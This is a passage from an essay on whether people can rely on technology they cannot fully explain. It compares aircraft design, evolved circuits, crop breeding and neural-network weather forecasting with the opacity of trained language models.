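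Engineers have no serious doubt that the equations for the flow of air, which date from the first half of the nineteenth century, apply to wings. Specialists still argue about how best to explain in words why the pressure above a wing is low, and in 2020 *Scientific American* ran an article by Ed Regis under a misleading headline saying that no one can explain why planes stay in the air. Many people learned at school that air going over the curved top of a wing must speed up to rejoin the air that went underneath. That explanation is as easy to follow as Watson's account of the holes in RNA, and just as wrong, since the upper air reaches the back of the wing first.

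The trouble is that the equations are extremely expensive to solve when the flow is turbulent, meaning full of eddies of many sizes. On a standard estimate, a simulation that follows every eddy needs a number of grid points that grows as $Re^{9/4}$, where $Re$, the Reynolds number, rises with the size and speed of the wing. A tenfold increase in $Re$ therefore needs nearly 180 times as many points. Designers usually calculate the average flow instead, but averaging creates a problem of its own. If $u$ is the speed of the air along the wing and $v$ its speed away from the surface, then

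$$\overline{uv} = \bar{u}\,\bar{v} + \overline{u'v'}$$

where a bar means an average and a dash means the departure from it. Suppose that $u$ and $v$ jump together between two states, 9 and −1 in one and 11 and 1 in the other. Their averages are 10 and 0, which multiply to 0, but the average of the products −9 and 11 is 1. The eddies carry momentum away from the surface even though the air on average doesn't move that way, and the average flow alone doesn't tell you how much.

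A turbulence model is a formula that estimates the missing term, using constants fitted to experiments on simpler flows. These models work well when the air follows the wing and much less well when it breaks away, as it does near a stall. So engineers also test scale models in wind tunnels, fly prototypes, and leave a margin for error. An airliner's structure must withstand 1.5 times the greatest load that engineers expect in service. In 1995, Boeing bent the wings of a test 777 until they broke, at 1.54 times that load. With a margin like this, engineers only need to be confident that the load on the wing will stay below a certain figure, not predict it exactly. The safe-intervention standard requires this sort of knowledge.

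Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian, gives many examples of engineers designing machines without a full theory of how they work in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990). Between 1916 and 1926, William Durand and Everett Lesley at Stanford tested long series of model propellers, varying the shape a little each time, because no theory was good enough to design from. In another case, the inventor David Davis sold an aircraft company a wing shape he had derived by an obscure method. It did so well in a wind tunnel in 1937 that the testers suspected their equipment, and the company used it on the B-24 bomber. The most likely explanation, found later, is that the shape happened to keep the air near the surface flowing smoothly over more of the wing than usual.

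Davis's wing is closer to the AI case than Newcomen's engine is, because Davis couldn't say why his wing was good. But others found a plausible reason within only a few years, and they already had the equations and knew what a wing was supposed to do.

### Who is it that doesn't know?

"Nobody understands how an airliner works" could mean that no single person knows all of it, which is true of airliners and many other things. John Hardwig's "Epistemic Dependence" (1985) discusses a physics article with 99 authors, which reported a measurement that none of them could have made alone. Some had built equipment and others had done calculations that their co-authors weren't competent to check. Hardwig concluded that either a person can know something based on evidence that only other people have, or the group knows it rather than any one person. Either way, the evidence exists, and someone who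 doubts a step can ask the person responsible for it.

The same sentence could also mean that the passengers don't know how an airliner works, although some of them may think they do. In experiments published in 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested how well people judge their own knowledge of how things work. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants first learned to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zip or a can opener. Next they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated themselves again, their ratings went down. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth, and found that people overestimated their knowledge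 of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta.

One likely cause is that people misread the question. People who ask how a wireless speaker works usually want to know which button to press, and *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that they may answer the hard question about its parts as if it were the easy one about its use. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld call understanding the parts mechanistic and understanding the use functional. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may mistake information they could easily look up or get from an AI for something they already know.

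The drop in ratings may not always come from finding a particular gap, however. Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining one thing can also lower people's ratings of their understanding of something unrelated. If failing to explain a zip makes you less sure that you understand earthquakes, then part of the effect is probably a general loss of confidence. The size of the drop is therefore a poor measure of how much people didn't know about zips, though this doesn't show that their original ratings were accurate.

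People get by with so little understanding because they know whom to ask. Keil, Stein and colleagues (2008), in *Discerning the Division of Cognitive Labor*, say that adults have a strong sense of how knowledge clusters in other people's minds, and use it to find the right expert and to support their own incomplete understanding. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, calls laypeople's explanations remarkably coarse and full of gaps, but mentions recent views that professional scientists' explanations have similar limits.

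Ruthenis meant a different kind of ignorance from these two. The passenger can ask a mechanic, and the mechanic can ask the engine's designers, but even the people who trained a language model don't know why it produced one word rather than another. Heck (2026) points out in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* that complete understanding of a phenomenon would require full knowledge of every variable and condition that affects it. Nobody ever has that, but the standard is too strict to be much use, because it puts the zip and the language model in the same class, although somebody can answer almost any ordinary question about the zip.

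### Parts with jobs

It isn't obvious why 99 physicists, or the thousands of people who design an airliner, should be able to put their separate pieces of knowledge together. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon gave a good account of what makes this possible. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, imagines a building with thick walls between the rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If $T_i$ is the temperature of cubicle $i$, heat flows roughly according to

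$$\frac{dT_i}{dt} = \sum_j r_{ij}\,(T_j - T_i)$$

where $r_{ij}$ says how easily heat passes between cubicles $i$ and $j$. It is large for neighbours in the same room, and either zero or smaller than some small number $\varepsilon$ for cubicles in different rooms. The cubicles in a room therefore soon reach the same temperature, almost regardless of what happens elsewhere, and the rooms even out much more slowly. After the first stage, one thermometer per room tells you everything you need to know about the building. Simon calls a system like this nearly decomposable.

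A nearly decomposable system takes much less work to study. In a building of ten rooms with ten cubicles each, there are 4,950 pairs of cubicles. If you can treat the rooms separately, you have 45 pairs in each room and 45 pairs of rooms, or 495 in all, and ten people can study one room each without talking much. Engineers design aeroplanes to be divisible in a similar way. The people who design the wing need to know the engine's weight and thrust and where it bolts on, but not the shape of its turbine blades. Because someone has written down what each part has to do, the team can understand the whole aeroplane even though no single member does.

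Simon thought that most complex systems in nature are nearly decomposable, and that systems in which everything affects everything else about equally are rare. But he admitted that they might only seem rare, because complex systems without a nearly decomposable structure may largely escape our understanding, and perhaps even our notice. He pointed out that a structure with no redundancy at all is "its own simplest description", a possibility Gyges raises about neural networks. The philosopher Paul Cilliers, who wrote an introduction to a reprint of Simon's paper, thought Simon was a little optimistic even about ordinary complex systems. Cilliers argued that the links that cut across the hierarchy are nonlinear, so we cannot assume their effects will be small.

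Deep Blue is a good example of a machine made of parts with specific jobs. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, its engineers knew what every number in it meant. This is an advocate's account, and the builders might have put it more cautiously, but it fits what they published. The program searched through possible continuations of the game, often at more than 100 million positions a second, and scored positions by adding up thousands of features, such as the safety of the king. The builders adjusted many of the values by trial, but each value belonged to a feature that someone had chosen and could name.

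Deep Blue's builders still couldn't predict its next move without running it. If they could, they could have beaten Kasparov themselves. Their knowledge was more useful when something went wrong. In the first game of the 1997 match, which the program was already losing, it made a pointless rook move. Murray Campbell, one of the builders, later told the writer Nate Silver that a bug had made it pick a move at random, and that the team fixed the bug by the next day. Deep Blue passes Byrnes's test because its builders could find and fix the fault.

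The Comet, the first jet airliner to carry passengers, was a harder case. One broke up near the island of Elba in January 1954, killing all 35 people on board. The investigators didn't know why, so the manufacturer made dozens of changes to deal with every cause anyone thought likely. The Comets went back into service in March, and another broke up near Naples sixteen days later.

The Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough then put the cabin of a third Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside to simulate flights. The cabin split after 3,057 flights, 1,221 real and the rest simulated, and the crack started at the corner of a window. Each flight had stretched the metal a little, and the stress at the corners was much higher than the designers had calculated. Wreckage from the sea off Elba showed the same kind of failure, and the public inquiry, which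 opened that October, accepted metal fatigue as the cause.

The designers had tested a section of the Comet's cabin for fatigue, and it had lasted for about 16,000 cycles. But they had earlier subjected that same section to about twice the normal pressure, which stretched the metal at the corners and happened to make it last longer, so the section they tested was slightly different from the cabins that flew. They knew what every part of the plane was for, but were badly wrong about how one of them would behave. Their knowledge did make the mistake easier to find. Because the cabin's job was to hold pressure, investigators could test it separately from the engines and the controls, and they had their answer within months.

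### A circuit that nobody designed

In 1996, Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, made a circuit that may be the closest precedent for a trained network. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the circuit, which had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be trivial with a clock to time the waves, but Thompson allowed no clock and no components outside the chip. Each part of the chip reacted in a few nanoseconds, roughly a hundred thousand times faster than the waves it had to measure. Many people thought the task was impossible.

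Thompson used a chip whose circuits a computer can rearrange by loading new settings into the chip's memory. Its basic units, called cells, can each perform a simple logical operation on signals from neighbouring cells. He used a corner of 10 by 10 cells, and 1,800 bits set what each cell did and where its signals went.

A computer began with 50 random strings and loaded each in turn onto the real chip. It played ten half-second tones in random order, five of each pitch, and recorded the total output $i_t$ during each tone $t$. The score was proportional to

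$$\left|\,k_1\sum_{t \in S_1} i_t \;-\; k_2\sum_{t \in S_{10}} i_t\,\right|$$

where $S_1$ and $S_{10}$ are the sets of low and high tones. Thompson chose the constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ so that a circuit that simply copied its input would score zero, because without this correction the search got stuck on such circuits. The program kept the best string and bred 49 others, mostly from the higher scorers, by splicing pairs together and flipping an average of 2.7 bits in each. Then it repeated the whole procedure.

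The best circuit in the first generation put out 5 volts regardless of its input. After 220 generations the best one more or less copied its input, and after about 4,100 the output was clean. The run took two or three weeks, while Thompson worked on something else. Thompson writes that some of the waveforms along the way would look utterly absurd to a digital designer. The chip's makers meant the cells to act as logic gates that are either on or off, but circuits were scored only on how well they worked, so they could also use the transistors' behavior between those two states.

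To find out which cells mattered, Thompson's program froze the output of one cell after another at a constant value, and undid the change if the circuit performed worse. Only 32 cells were necessary, and some of them had no connected path to the output. One cell's output was connected to nothing, yet the circuit performed much worse when he froze that cell. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields. His complete list of settings and complete wiring diagram did not show how the circuit worked.

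The circuit was also sensitive to its surroundings. It worked perfectly over the 10 °C range in which it had evolved, but it made mistakes when Thompson put a 60-watt bulb beside the chip or opened the laboratory windows on a cold evening. When he loaded it onto a different corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent, though another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

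Thompson and a colleague later investigated how the circuit worked. They measured its power consumption, routed internal signals to the outside one at a time, simulated it, and rebuilt it from separate components. Whenever the input went high, all the cells settled into a fixed state within about 20 nanoseconds and stayed there until the input went low. Within 200 nanoseconds after that, the circuit correctly indicated how long the input had been high, although no change had been visible while the cells were in the fixed state. One part of the circuit started to oscillate in one of two slightly different ways, depending on how long the input had been high, and two other parts turned the difference into a steady output. The unconnected cells lay along the path between these parts and seem to have adjusted the delays.

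The researchers couldn't find out where the circuit stored the length of the wave. The simulation and the rebuilt version both failed to do the task, so the answer probably lay in the physics of that particular chip, perhaps in a small electrical charge that slowly built up or leaked away. But because every wave reset the whole circuit to the same logical state, they could conclude that it was very unlikely to run well for weeks and then fail on its own, which no short test could have established. They had come some way towards meeting the safe-intervention standard without understanding a central part of the mechanism.

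Thompson explains why conventional circuits don't have this problem. Designers break a system into smaller parts that people can understand, restrict how the parts affect each other, and repeat this at each higher level. Nothing in the chip's evolution favored this structure. Simon thought that natural evolution usually does favor it, and in *Near decomposability and the speed of evolution* (2002) he tried to explain why all multicelled organisms seem to be nearly decomposable. Selection can therefore produce systems that separate into parts, but it isn't guaranteed to.

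Like Thompson's circuit, a trained network is the result of many small changes guided by a score, and its makers can print out every setting without seeing how it works. A network is easier to study in one respect, because its calculation doesn't depend on stray electrical effects and everything that affects the output appears in the forward pass. The circuit shows that engineers can make a working machine and fail to explain it fully. But it is poor evidence about how hard networks will be to explain, because it had 1,800 bits while a network has billions of parameters, and because the hardest part of the circuit to explain was a physical effect that has no counterpart in a network.

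### Crops

People were making things by selection long before they built circuits. Farmers in Mexico began turning a wild grass called teosinte into maize about 9,000 years ago by planting seed from the plants they liked. They knew nothing about genes, and biologists did not begin to identify the genes responsible until the 1990s. Breeders today know much more, but they can still select for a trait without knowing what else has come with it.

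This has occasionally caused trouble. In 1967 American breeders released a potato called Lenape, which made excellent crisps. They withdrew it in 1970 after it turned out to contain high levels of the natural poisons that make green potatoes dangerous. That same year, a fungus destroyed about 15 per cent of the US maize crop. Most of the country's maize carried a trait that stops plants producing pollen, which saved seed companies from having to remove the tassels by hand. The trait also made the plants unusually vulnerable to one strain of the fungus. Two researchers in the Philippines, Mercado and Lantican, had reported in 1961 that maize with this trait was more susceptible to the fungus, but American farmers were still planting it almost everywhere in 1970.

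Crops are strong evidence that people have relied on technology they couldn't explain, since nearly everyone depended on them for food for thousands of years before anyone could say how they worked. Many drugs belong with crops in Byrnes's sorting, for similar reasons. But crops also give some support to Ruthenis's reply, because their safety record comes largely from long experience of eating them and not from selection itself, and the Lenape potato was a new variety of a very familiar food.

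### What is left of "unprecedented"

Amodei's word is better supported as a claim about machines than about all technology, since some earlier technologies worked before anyone could explain them. Newcomen, the makers of the Comet and the Deep Blue team all chose their parts for a purpose, even though Newcomen lacked a theory of heat, the Comet's makers didn't know how strong some of its metal was, and the Deep Blue team couldn't predict its next move. Thompson's circuit is an exception, but it was a laboratory demonstration that did one small task, and nobody built an industry on it. Before large neural networks, most of the things that people had made by selection and relied on heavily were living things, which changed slowly. Maize took thousands of years to develop, so farmers had plenty of time to find out what each change had done, whereas a company can train a new language model and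 release it to millions of people within a year.

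## Does forecasting the weather amount to understanding it?

Nobody made the weather, but meteorologists know far more about how it works than the first farmers knew about maize. The equations that engineers use for the air around a wing also apply to storms, and no meteorologist seriously doubts them. But nobody can say whether it will rain in Leeds on a given afternoon three weeks from now. In the last few years, meteorologists have also started using neural networks that often forecast better than programs built on the equations, despite being given none.

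### A forecast, step by step

Around 1900, the American Cleveland Abbe and the Norwegian Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed using physics to calculate future weather from measurements of the current atmosphere. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) lists the laws this requires: the laws of motion for a fluid on a rotating planet, the conservation of mass and energy, and the gas law that connects pressure, density and temperature.

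Nobody can solve these equations exactly, so a forecasting program divides the atmosphere into boxes and time into short steps. Suppose it is 12 °C here and 10 °C in the next box, whose centre is 100 km to the west, and the wind blows from the west at 10 metres per second. In an hour the air moves 36 km, or 0.36 of the way from one centre to the next, so the new temperature here is

$$12 - 0.36 \times (12 - 10) = 11.28\ ^\circ\text{C}$$

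The program also does sums like this for wind, pressure and moisture, adds the effects of sunshine and friction, and repeats the process from the new values. According to Bauer and colleagues, forecasting centres were doing this at about half a billion points per time step by 2015.

The English mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson tried to calculate the weather by hand while serving with an ambulance unit in France during the First World War. He worked out how the pressure at a place in Germany would have changed over six hours on 20 May 1910, and published the result in 1922. The real pressure had hardly changed, but he calculated a rise of 145 hectopascals, roughly the difference between a fine summer's day and the centre of one of the strongest hurricanes on record.

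Richardson's forecast was badly wrong even though his physics was sound. The winds and pressures he started from were slightly out of balance with each other, and in his calculation the mismatch set off huge pressure waves that the real atmosphere didn't contain. Many decades later, the Irish meteorologist Peter Lynch smoothed the starting data, repeated the calculation on a computer, and got a small, believable change in pressure.

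A team from Princeton made the first computer forecasts in 1950, using simplified equations to predict weather that had already happened, and a group in Stockholm made the first real-time ones in 1954. Computers weren't fast enough for the full equations until the 1970s. Even now they can't follow every cloud, because many clouds are much smaller than the boxes, so modellers use formulas called parameterisations to estimate how, on average, the clouds in a box affect its heat, moisture and wind. These formulas do the same job as the turbulence models that aircraft designers use, and they have the same weakness, which is that modellers have to choose them partly by how well they work.

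The program also needs a starting value for every box, and most boxes contain no instruments. Forecasters begin with their own previous short-range forecast and correct it with whatever measurements arrive, which they call data assimilation. In the simplest case, with a forecast $x_f$ and a measurement $y$ of the same temperature, the best estimate is

$$x = x_f + \frac{\sigma_f^2}{\sigma_f^2 + \sigma_y^2}\,(y - x_f)$$

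where $\sigma_f$ and $\sigma_y$ are the typical errors of the forecast and the measurement. If the forecast is 10 °C with a typical error of 1, and a satellite reading is 12 °C with a typical error of 2, the estimate is 10.4 °C. In 1997 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began doing a much larger version of this sum, which fits the whole atmosphere to several hours of measurements at once.

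All this has steadily improved forecasts. Bauer and colleagues report that forecasts for three to ten days ahead have gained about a day per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. ThatsMaths' *Weather Forecasts get Better and Better* (2020) gives the same rate over a longer period, with one-week forecasts in 2020 about as good as three-day forecasts in 1980. In 2012, forecasters predicted Hurricane Sandy's strange westward turn eight days ahead.

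### Why forecasts run out

In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a simple computer model of the weather from the middle of an earlier run. He typed in the numbers from a printout, which showed three decimal places where the computer had used six. The new run matched the old one for a while, then produced completely different weather.

The arithmetic behind this is simple. If errors double every $d$ days, an initial error $e_0$ grows after $t$ days to

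$$e(t) = e_0 \times 2^{t/d}$$

and it reaches some size $E$, at which the forecast is useless, after $d \log_2(E/e_0)$ days. Cutting the initial error by a factor $k$ therefore buys an extra $d \log_2 k$ days. If $d$ is 2, a tenfold improvement buys about 6.6 days and a hundredfold improvement about 13.3. Two days is close to the real figure. Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), give a doubling time of about a day for errors the size of today's, but they measure the square of the error, so the error itself takes about two days to double.

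On this arithmetic, extra days get very expensive but never run out. With good enough instruments people could forecast next year's weather.

Lorenz argued in 1969 that they couldn't, because small-scale errors grow faster than large-scale ones. An error about one thundercloud matters within an hour or so, while an error about a storm system a thousand kilometres across takes days to become serious. Suppose you measure everything perfectly except the smallest eddies. Your errors there soon spoil the forecast for eddies twice the size, which then spoil eddies twice as large again, and so on up to the largest weather systems. On a standard theory of turbulence, each halving of size multiplies the time a step takes by $2^{-2/3}$, or about 0.63. If the last and slowest step takes five days (an illustrative figure), all the steps together take

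$$5 + 3.15 + 1.98 + 1.25 + \dots = \frac{5}{1 - 0.63} \approx 13.5 \text{ days}$$

Measuring eddies half as big adds one more term to the sum, and the terms soon become tiny. The first ten add up to about 13.4 days, so perfect knowledge of all smaller eddies would extend the forecast by only about three hours. People often call this limit the butterfly effect, though many use the phrase for any sensitivity to small errors.

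Later simulations have added more physics to the argument. In the account that Selz and Craig summarise, tiny errors first grow very quickly inside storm clouds, and within 6 to 12 hours two forecasts that began almost identically have quite different clouds. Waves and outflowing air then spread the differences, which finally grow into different large-scale weather. When Selz and Craig ran a physics-based model with smaller and smaller starting errors, the useful range of its forecasts levelled off at 12 to 13 days, though the exact number depends on how accurate a forecast must be to count as useful. They also cite an estimate that this limit begins to matter only once starting errors fall to about a tenth of today's, so forecasters can still hope for most of those 6.6 days.

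### Knowing why without knowing when

Meteorologists can still explain storms. Rising air expands and cools, by about 10 °C per kilometre if it contains no cloud. Suppose the surrounding air gets 8 °C colder with each kilometre of height. A rising parcel of clear air soon becomes colder and denser than the air around it, and sinks back. But if the parcel is moist enough for cloud to form, the condensing water releases heat, so the parcel cools by only about 6 °C per kilometre, stays warmer than its surroundings, and keeps rising. This is why thunderstorms tend to form on humid days with cold air overhead, and why drying the air near the ground would stop them.

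The large storms that cross the Atlantic and Pacific in winter have a similar explanation. In the late 1940s Jule Charney and Eric Eady showed that the temperature difference between the tropics and the poles makes the westerly winds unstable, so that small waves in them grow into storms. Eady's equations were far too simple to forecast any actual storm, but they gave roughly the right size (a few thousand kilometres) and growth time (a day or two). This explanation is close to what de Regt asks for, since a meteorologist can use it to see what will follow from a change in the winds without doing the full calculation. It also resembles 1a3orn's small labelled graph.

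Meteorologists also know roughly how far to trust each forecast. Forecasting centres run the same model many times, as an ensemble, from starting conditions that differ by about as much as the measurements might be wrong. If it rains on your town in 35 of 50 runs, the chance of rain is about 70 per cent. Forecasters can check these figures by counting how often it rained on days with a 70 per cent chance. An ensemble can also reveal several distinct possibilities. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) shows that the runs of ECMWF's ensemble for Typhoon Bualoi in 2025 split into separate clusters of positions a few days ahead, which a single average position would have hidden.

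When a forecast goes wrong, researchers can often answer Byrnes's question, "why did it do that?" Bauer and colleagues describe a six-day forecast for 15 February 2014 that was badly wrong over Europe because a wave in the forecast's high-altitude winds was out of phase with the real one. Researchers traced the wave to the tropical east Pacific, where there were few wind measurements. They then reran the forecast while nudging that region towards what had really happened, and the error over Europe fell by about half.

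People can understand something well without being able to predict its details. Lorenz's work on how far ahead the weather can be predicted is part of understanding the weather, because it explains why forecasts fail and roughly when.

### A simulation can be hard to understand too

Bauer and colleagues call accurate prediction a touchstone of scientific understanding. The climate scientist Isaac Held, in *The Gap between Simulation and Understanding in Climate Modeling* (2005), thought the gap between the two was growing. Climate models solve much the same equations as weather models, but over decades, and they had become too elaborate for their builders to explain their behavior. Held thinks we understand a complicated system mostly by relating it to simpler ones, and a good simulation of the climate isn't much simpler than the climate itself.

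Held argues that understanding a climate model has practical value, beyond satisfying theorists. Modellers might not need to understand the whole model if they could test every component separately, as Simon's nearly decomposable systems allow. Held agrees that they can do this for some components. For example, they can check the code for sunlight and heat radiation in clear air against much more detailed calculations, which rest on laboratory measurements. But in 2005 there was little agreement about how to represent tropical storm clouds, so modellers tried ideas and kept what worked, which Held calls tinkering. Many models produced a second band of tropical rain in the eastern Pacific that shouldn't have been there. Someone who knew which feature of the cloud formulas exaggerated it could fix it with much less guesswork.

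Held's remedy is a hierarchy of models, each adding one source of complexity to the one below. Biologists already have such a hierarchy in bacteria, fruit flies and mice, and because of evolution, much of what they learn from these organisms applies to people. Climate scientists have no simpler Earths to study, so they have to build models and agree on a few to study in common. Held's preferred equivalent of *E. coli* is a 1956 model that divides the atmosphere into two layers and leaves out water vapour. The next model up is an imaginary planet with the same surface everywhere. Three ways of representing storm clouds on this planet gave three quite different patterns of tropical rain, and Held wanted to know which difference between the formulas was responsible.

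Somebody wrote every formula in Held's models and can say what it stands for. The builders can't explain how the formulas act together, but that is a smaller gap in understanding than the one the makers of a language model face.

### Forecasting without the equations

A learned weather model is a neural network $N$ that takes the state of the atmosphere $x$ and produces the state a few hours later:

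$$x(t + \Delta t) = N(x(t))$$

The step $\Delta t$ is usually between 6 and 24 hours, and the program feeds the output back in to forecast further ahead. Training adjusts the parameters until the network's outputs match what came next in about 40 years of past weather. Most of these networks learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's weather that ECMWF made by data assimilation, using a physics-based model to fill in the gaps between measurements. The networks therefore depend heavily on that model's equations, even though they don't contain them.

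Few people expected this to work so well. Lorenz had looked into forecasting by finding a past day that resembled today and seeing what happened next, but concluded that good matches were far too rare. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions an estimate that finding a good match would take $10^{30}$ years of records. The networks probably need far less data partly because they can learn from similar weather in different parts of the world, without having to match the whole globe at once.

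ECMWF began running its own learned model, AIFS, alongside its physics-based one in February 2025, and the US weather agency NOAA introduced its own learned models that December. US hurricane forecasters tried out Google DeepMind's experimental cyclone forecasts during the 2025 season. In 2026, Selz and Craig described such models as widely used in everyday forecasting.

Chalumeau and colleagues compared ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with two learned ones from Google DeepMind, FGN and GenCast, on tropical cyclones from 2025. FGN forecast the storm's position better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90 per cent of the 41 storms they could score, and GenCast did so for 78 per cent. FGN was also better at placing the strongest winds within a storm. But both learned models underestimated peak winds at short and medium range, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10 per cent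 of the reference. ERA5 also underestimates cyclone winds, and the learned models kept much of this bias even after further training on better data.

### What the networks learned

Good scores don't reveal whether a network has learned how air behaves or only which weather maps tend to follow which. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, tried to find out by giving Pangu-Weather, an early learned model, situations unlike any it had trained on. They started from the average weather for a season, $\bar{x}$, and at each step subtracted the change that the network would have made to that average:

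$$x(t+1) = N(x(t)) - \big[N(\bar{x}) - \bar{x}\big] + f$$

Without a disturbance, the average weather now stays exactly the same, so any change must come from a disturbance the researchers add, either at the start or through the extra term $f$. They expected a local disturbance to affect the whole globe at once, because nothing in the training prevented it.

One test started the network's forecast with an area of low pressure in the middle of the atmosphere, at 40° north, with no wind around it, which never happens in nature. Real air would start to flow towards the low, and the Earth's rotation would gradually turn it until it circled the low instead. In the network's forecast, the wind was blowing inwards at about 5 metres per second after one hour. By three hours it had doubled in speed and begun to turn clockwise, and by six hours it was blowing nearly in a circle around the low. At the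 equator, where the Earth's rotation has much less effect, the wind turned more slowly.

Another test put a patch of low pressure over the tropical Atlantic. Patches less than about 5 hectopascals below normal pressure barely developed, but stronger ones quickly grew into hurricanes. When Hakim and Masanam removed all the water vapour from a case that had produced a hurricane, the storm died out. In the other two tests, steady heating over the tropics sent out the expected pattern of waves, and a disturbance in the winds over the North Pacific grew into realistic winter storms.

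These are interventions of the kind Woodward asks for, and they are good evidence that the network had learned real physical relationships. The evidence is mostly qualitative, since Hakim and Masanam compared the results with theory and earlier studies rather than with a physics-based model running the same experiments. They could recognise correct results, such as the wind turning, only because meteorologists already had a theory of how wind and pressure come into balance.

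Learned weather models fail to reproduce the butterfly effect correctly. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, found no sign of it in Pangu-Weather, and their 2026 study tested six learned models of very different designs. They ran each model five times from starting conditions that differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty. In a detailed physics-based model, the energy of the differences between runs grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, mostly where it was raining. Some of the learned models showed no fast growth at all, which would imply that better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely. Others showed fast growth, but across the whole globe rather than mainly where it was raining. In two of these, the fast growth disappeared when Selz and Craig ran the same network on an ordinary processor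 instead of a graphics chip, so it came from rounding errors in the hardware.

This hardly matters yet for everyday forecasts, because today's starting errors are much larger than those in the test, but it matters a lot if you want to use a network to study the atmosphere. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025), Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim adjusted a learned model's starting conditions with hindsight and got skilful forecasts more than a month ahead, which they take as evidence against the two-week limit. But a model that doesn't reproduce the butterfly effect properly is a poor tool for finding out whether that effect limits forecasts, and Selz and Craig trust the physics-based models more on this question.

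Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggest that the networks forecast well partly because they don't reproduce the butterfly effect. Their training data leave out small, fast processes such as individual clouds. The networks learn how those processes affect the large-scale weather on average, without following the details in which errors grow fastest. The team tested the idea on a toy atmosphere that Lorenz devised, with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on every variable at the finest time step behaved much more like the real system, including something like a butterfly effect. But their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of networks trained only on the slow variables at longer intervals.

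Pangu-Weather showed the same trade-off. The version that uses 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version that uses one-hour steps showed faster error growth but was useful for only 2.0 days. This second result is less convincing because the hourly version takes 24 times as many steps, so its own mistakes have more chances to accumulate.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to run the weather backwards. This ought to be nearly impossible, much as you can't tell from a cup of milky coffee how the milk swirled when you poured it in. Yet one network usefully reconstructed the weather up to 6.5 days back, compared with 9.1 days forward. Here too the team attributes the result to small-scale detail missing from the training data, because in the toy atmosphere the backward forecasts blew up once that detail was included.

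On Strevens's view of idealised models, leaving out individual clouds is harmless if they make no difference to the question being asked. Their average effect seems to be enough for forecasting next week's large-scale weather, but individual clouds are crucial to how far ahead anyone could ever forecast. A physicist who leaves something out of an equation usually knows what it was, whereas researchers had to run experiments to discover what the networks had left out.

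### Storms stronger than any on record

Missing physics is most dangerous when the weather is unlike anything in the training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested this with a network called FourCastNet. They trained five versions on weather from 1979 to 2015, but removed every sample that contained a hurricane or typhoon of Category 3 or above anywhere in the world from one version's training data. They then tested the networks on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

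The version trained without strong storms couldn't forecast them. According to envfluids, the website of the authors' research group, the network didn't extrapolate from weaker storms to stronger ones, but it showed promise at forecasting strong storms in one region after training on them in another. The second finding is somewhat reassuring, because a storm like the one that's coming has usually happened somewhere in the world, but it doesn't help with a storm stronger than any on record. A physics-based model may also get such a storm wrong, but its equations don't depend on anyone having seen one before.

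Neural networks can also forecast a storm poorly when it behaves unusually, even if it isn't especially strong. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather beat physics-based models on typhoon tracks overall, but did worse on rare sudden turns such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023. Chalumeau and colleagues see their results as a partial reply to such worries, since the newer networks beat the physics-based ensemble by a wider margin around cyclones than globally. This is a fair reply about cyclones in general, which are rare in the training data but not absent. However, their study didn't withhold any storms from training, so it doesn't refute the result of Sun and colleagues.

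Some researchers now use weather models to simulate storms that nobody has seen. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the starting conditions for Hurricane Fiona, which went north over the Atlantic in 2022, until their model produced a storm that followed a track like Hurricane Sandy's, with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's. This could help people plan sea defences, but no record can confirm that the real atmosphere would have done the same, so the case for believing the model's result has to come from physics.

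The networks have earned a good deal of trust on ordinary weather without anyone explaining their internal computation, because forecasters find out within days whether a forecast was right, and forecasts don't affect the weather. 1a3orn is also right that people basically understand weather, but this understanding came from a century of physics and wouldn't have come from good forecasts alone. Understanding is most valuable when the two kinds of model disagree. Suppose a network forecasts a moderate hurricane over exceptionally warm water. A forecaster who knows that warm water feeds hurricanes, and that the network's training data includes none as strong as this water could support, has good reason to prepare for something worse, even if the network did well last season.

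## How can doctors act on the immune system without a full account of it?

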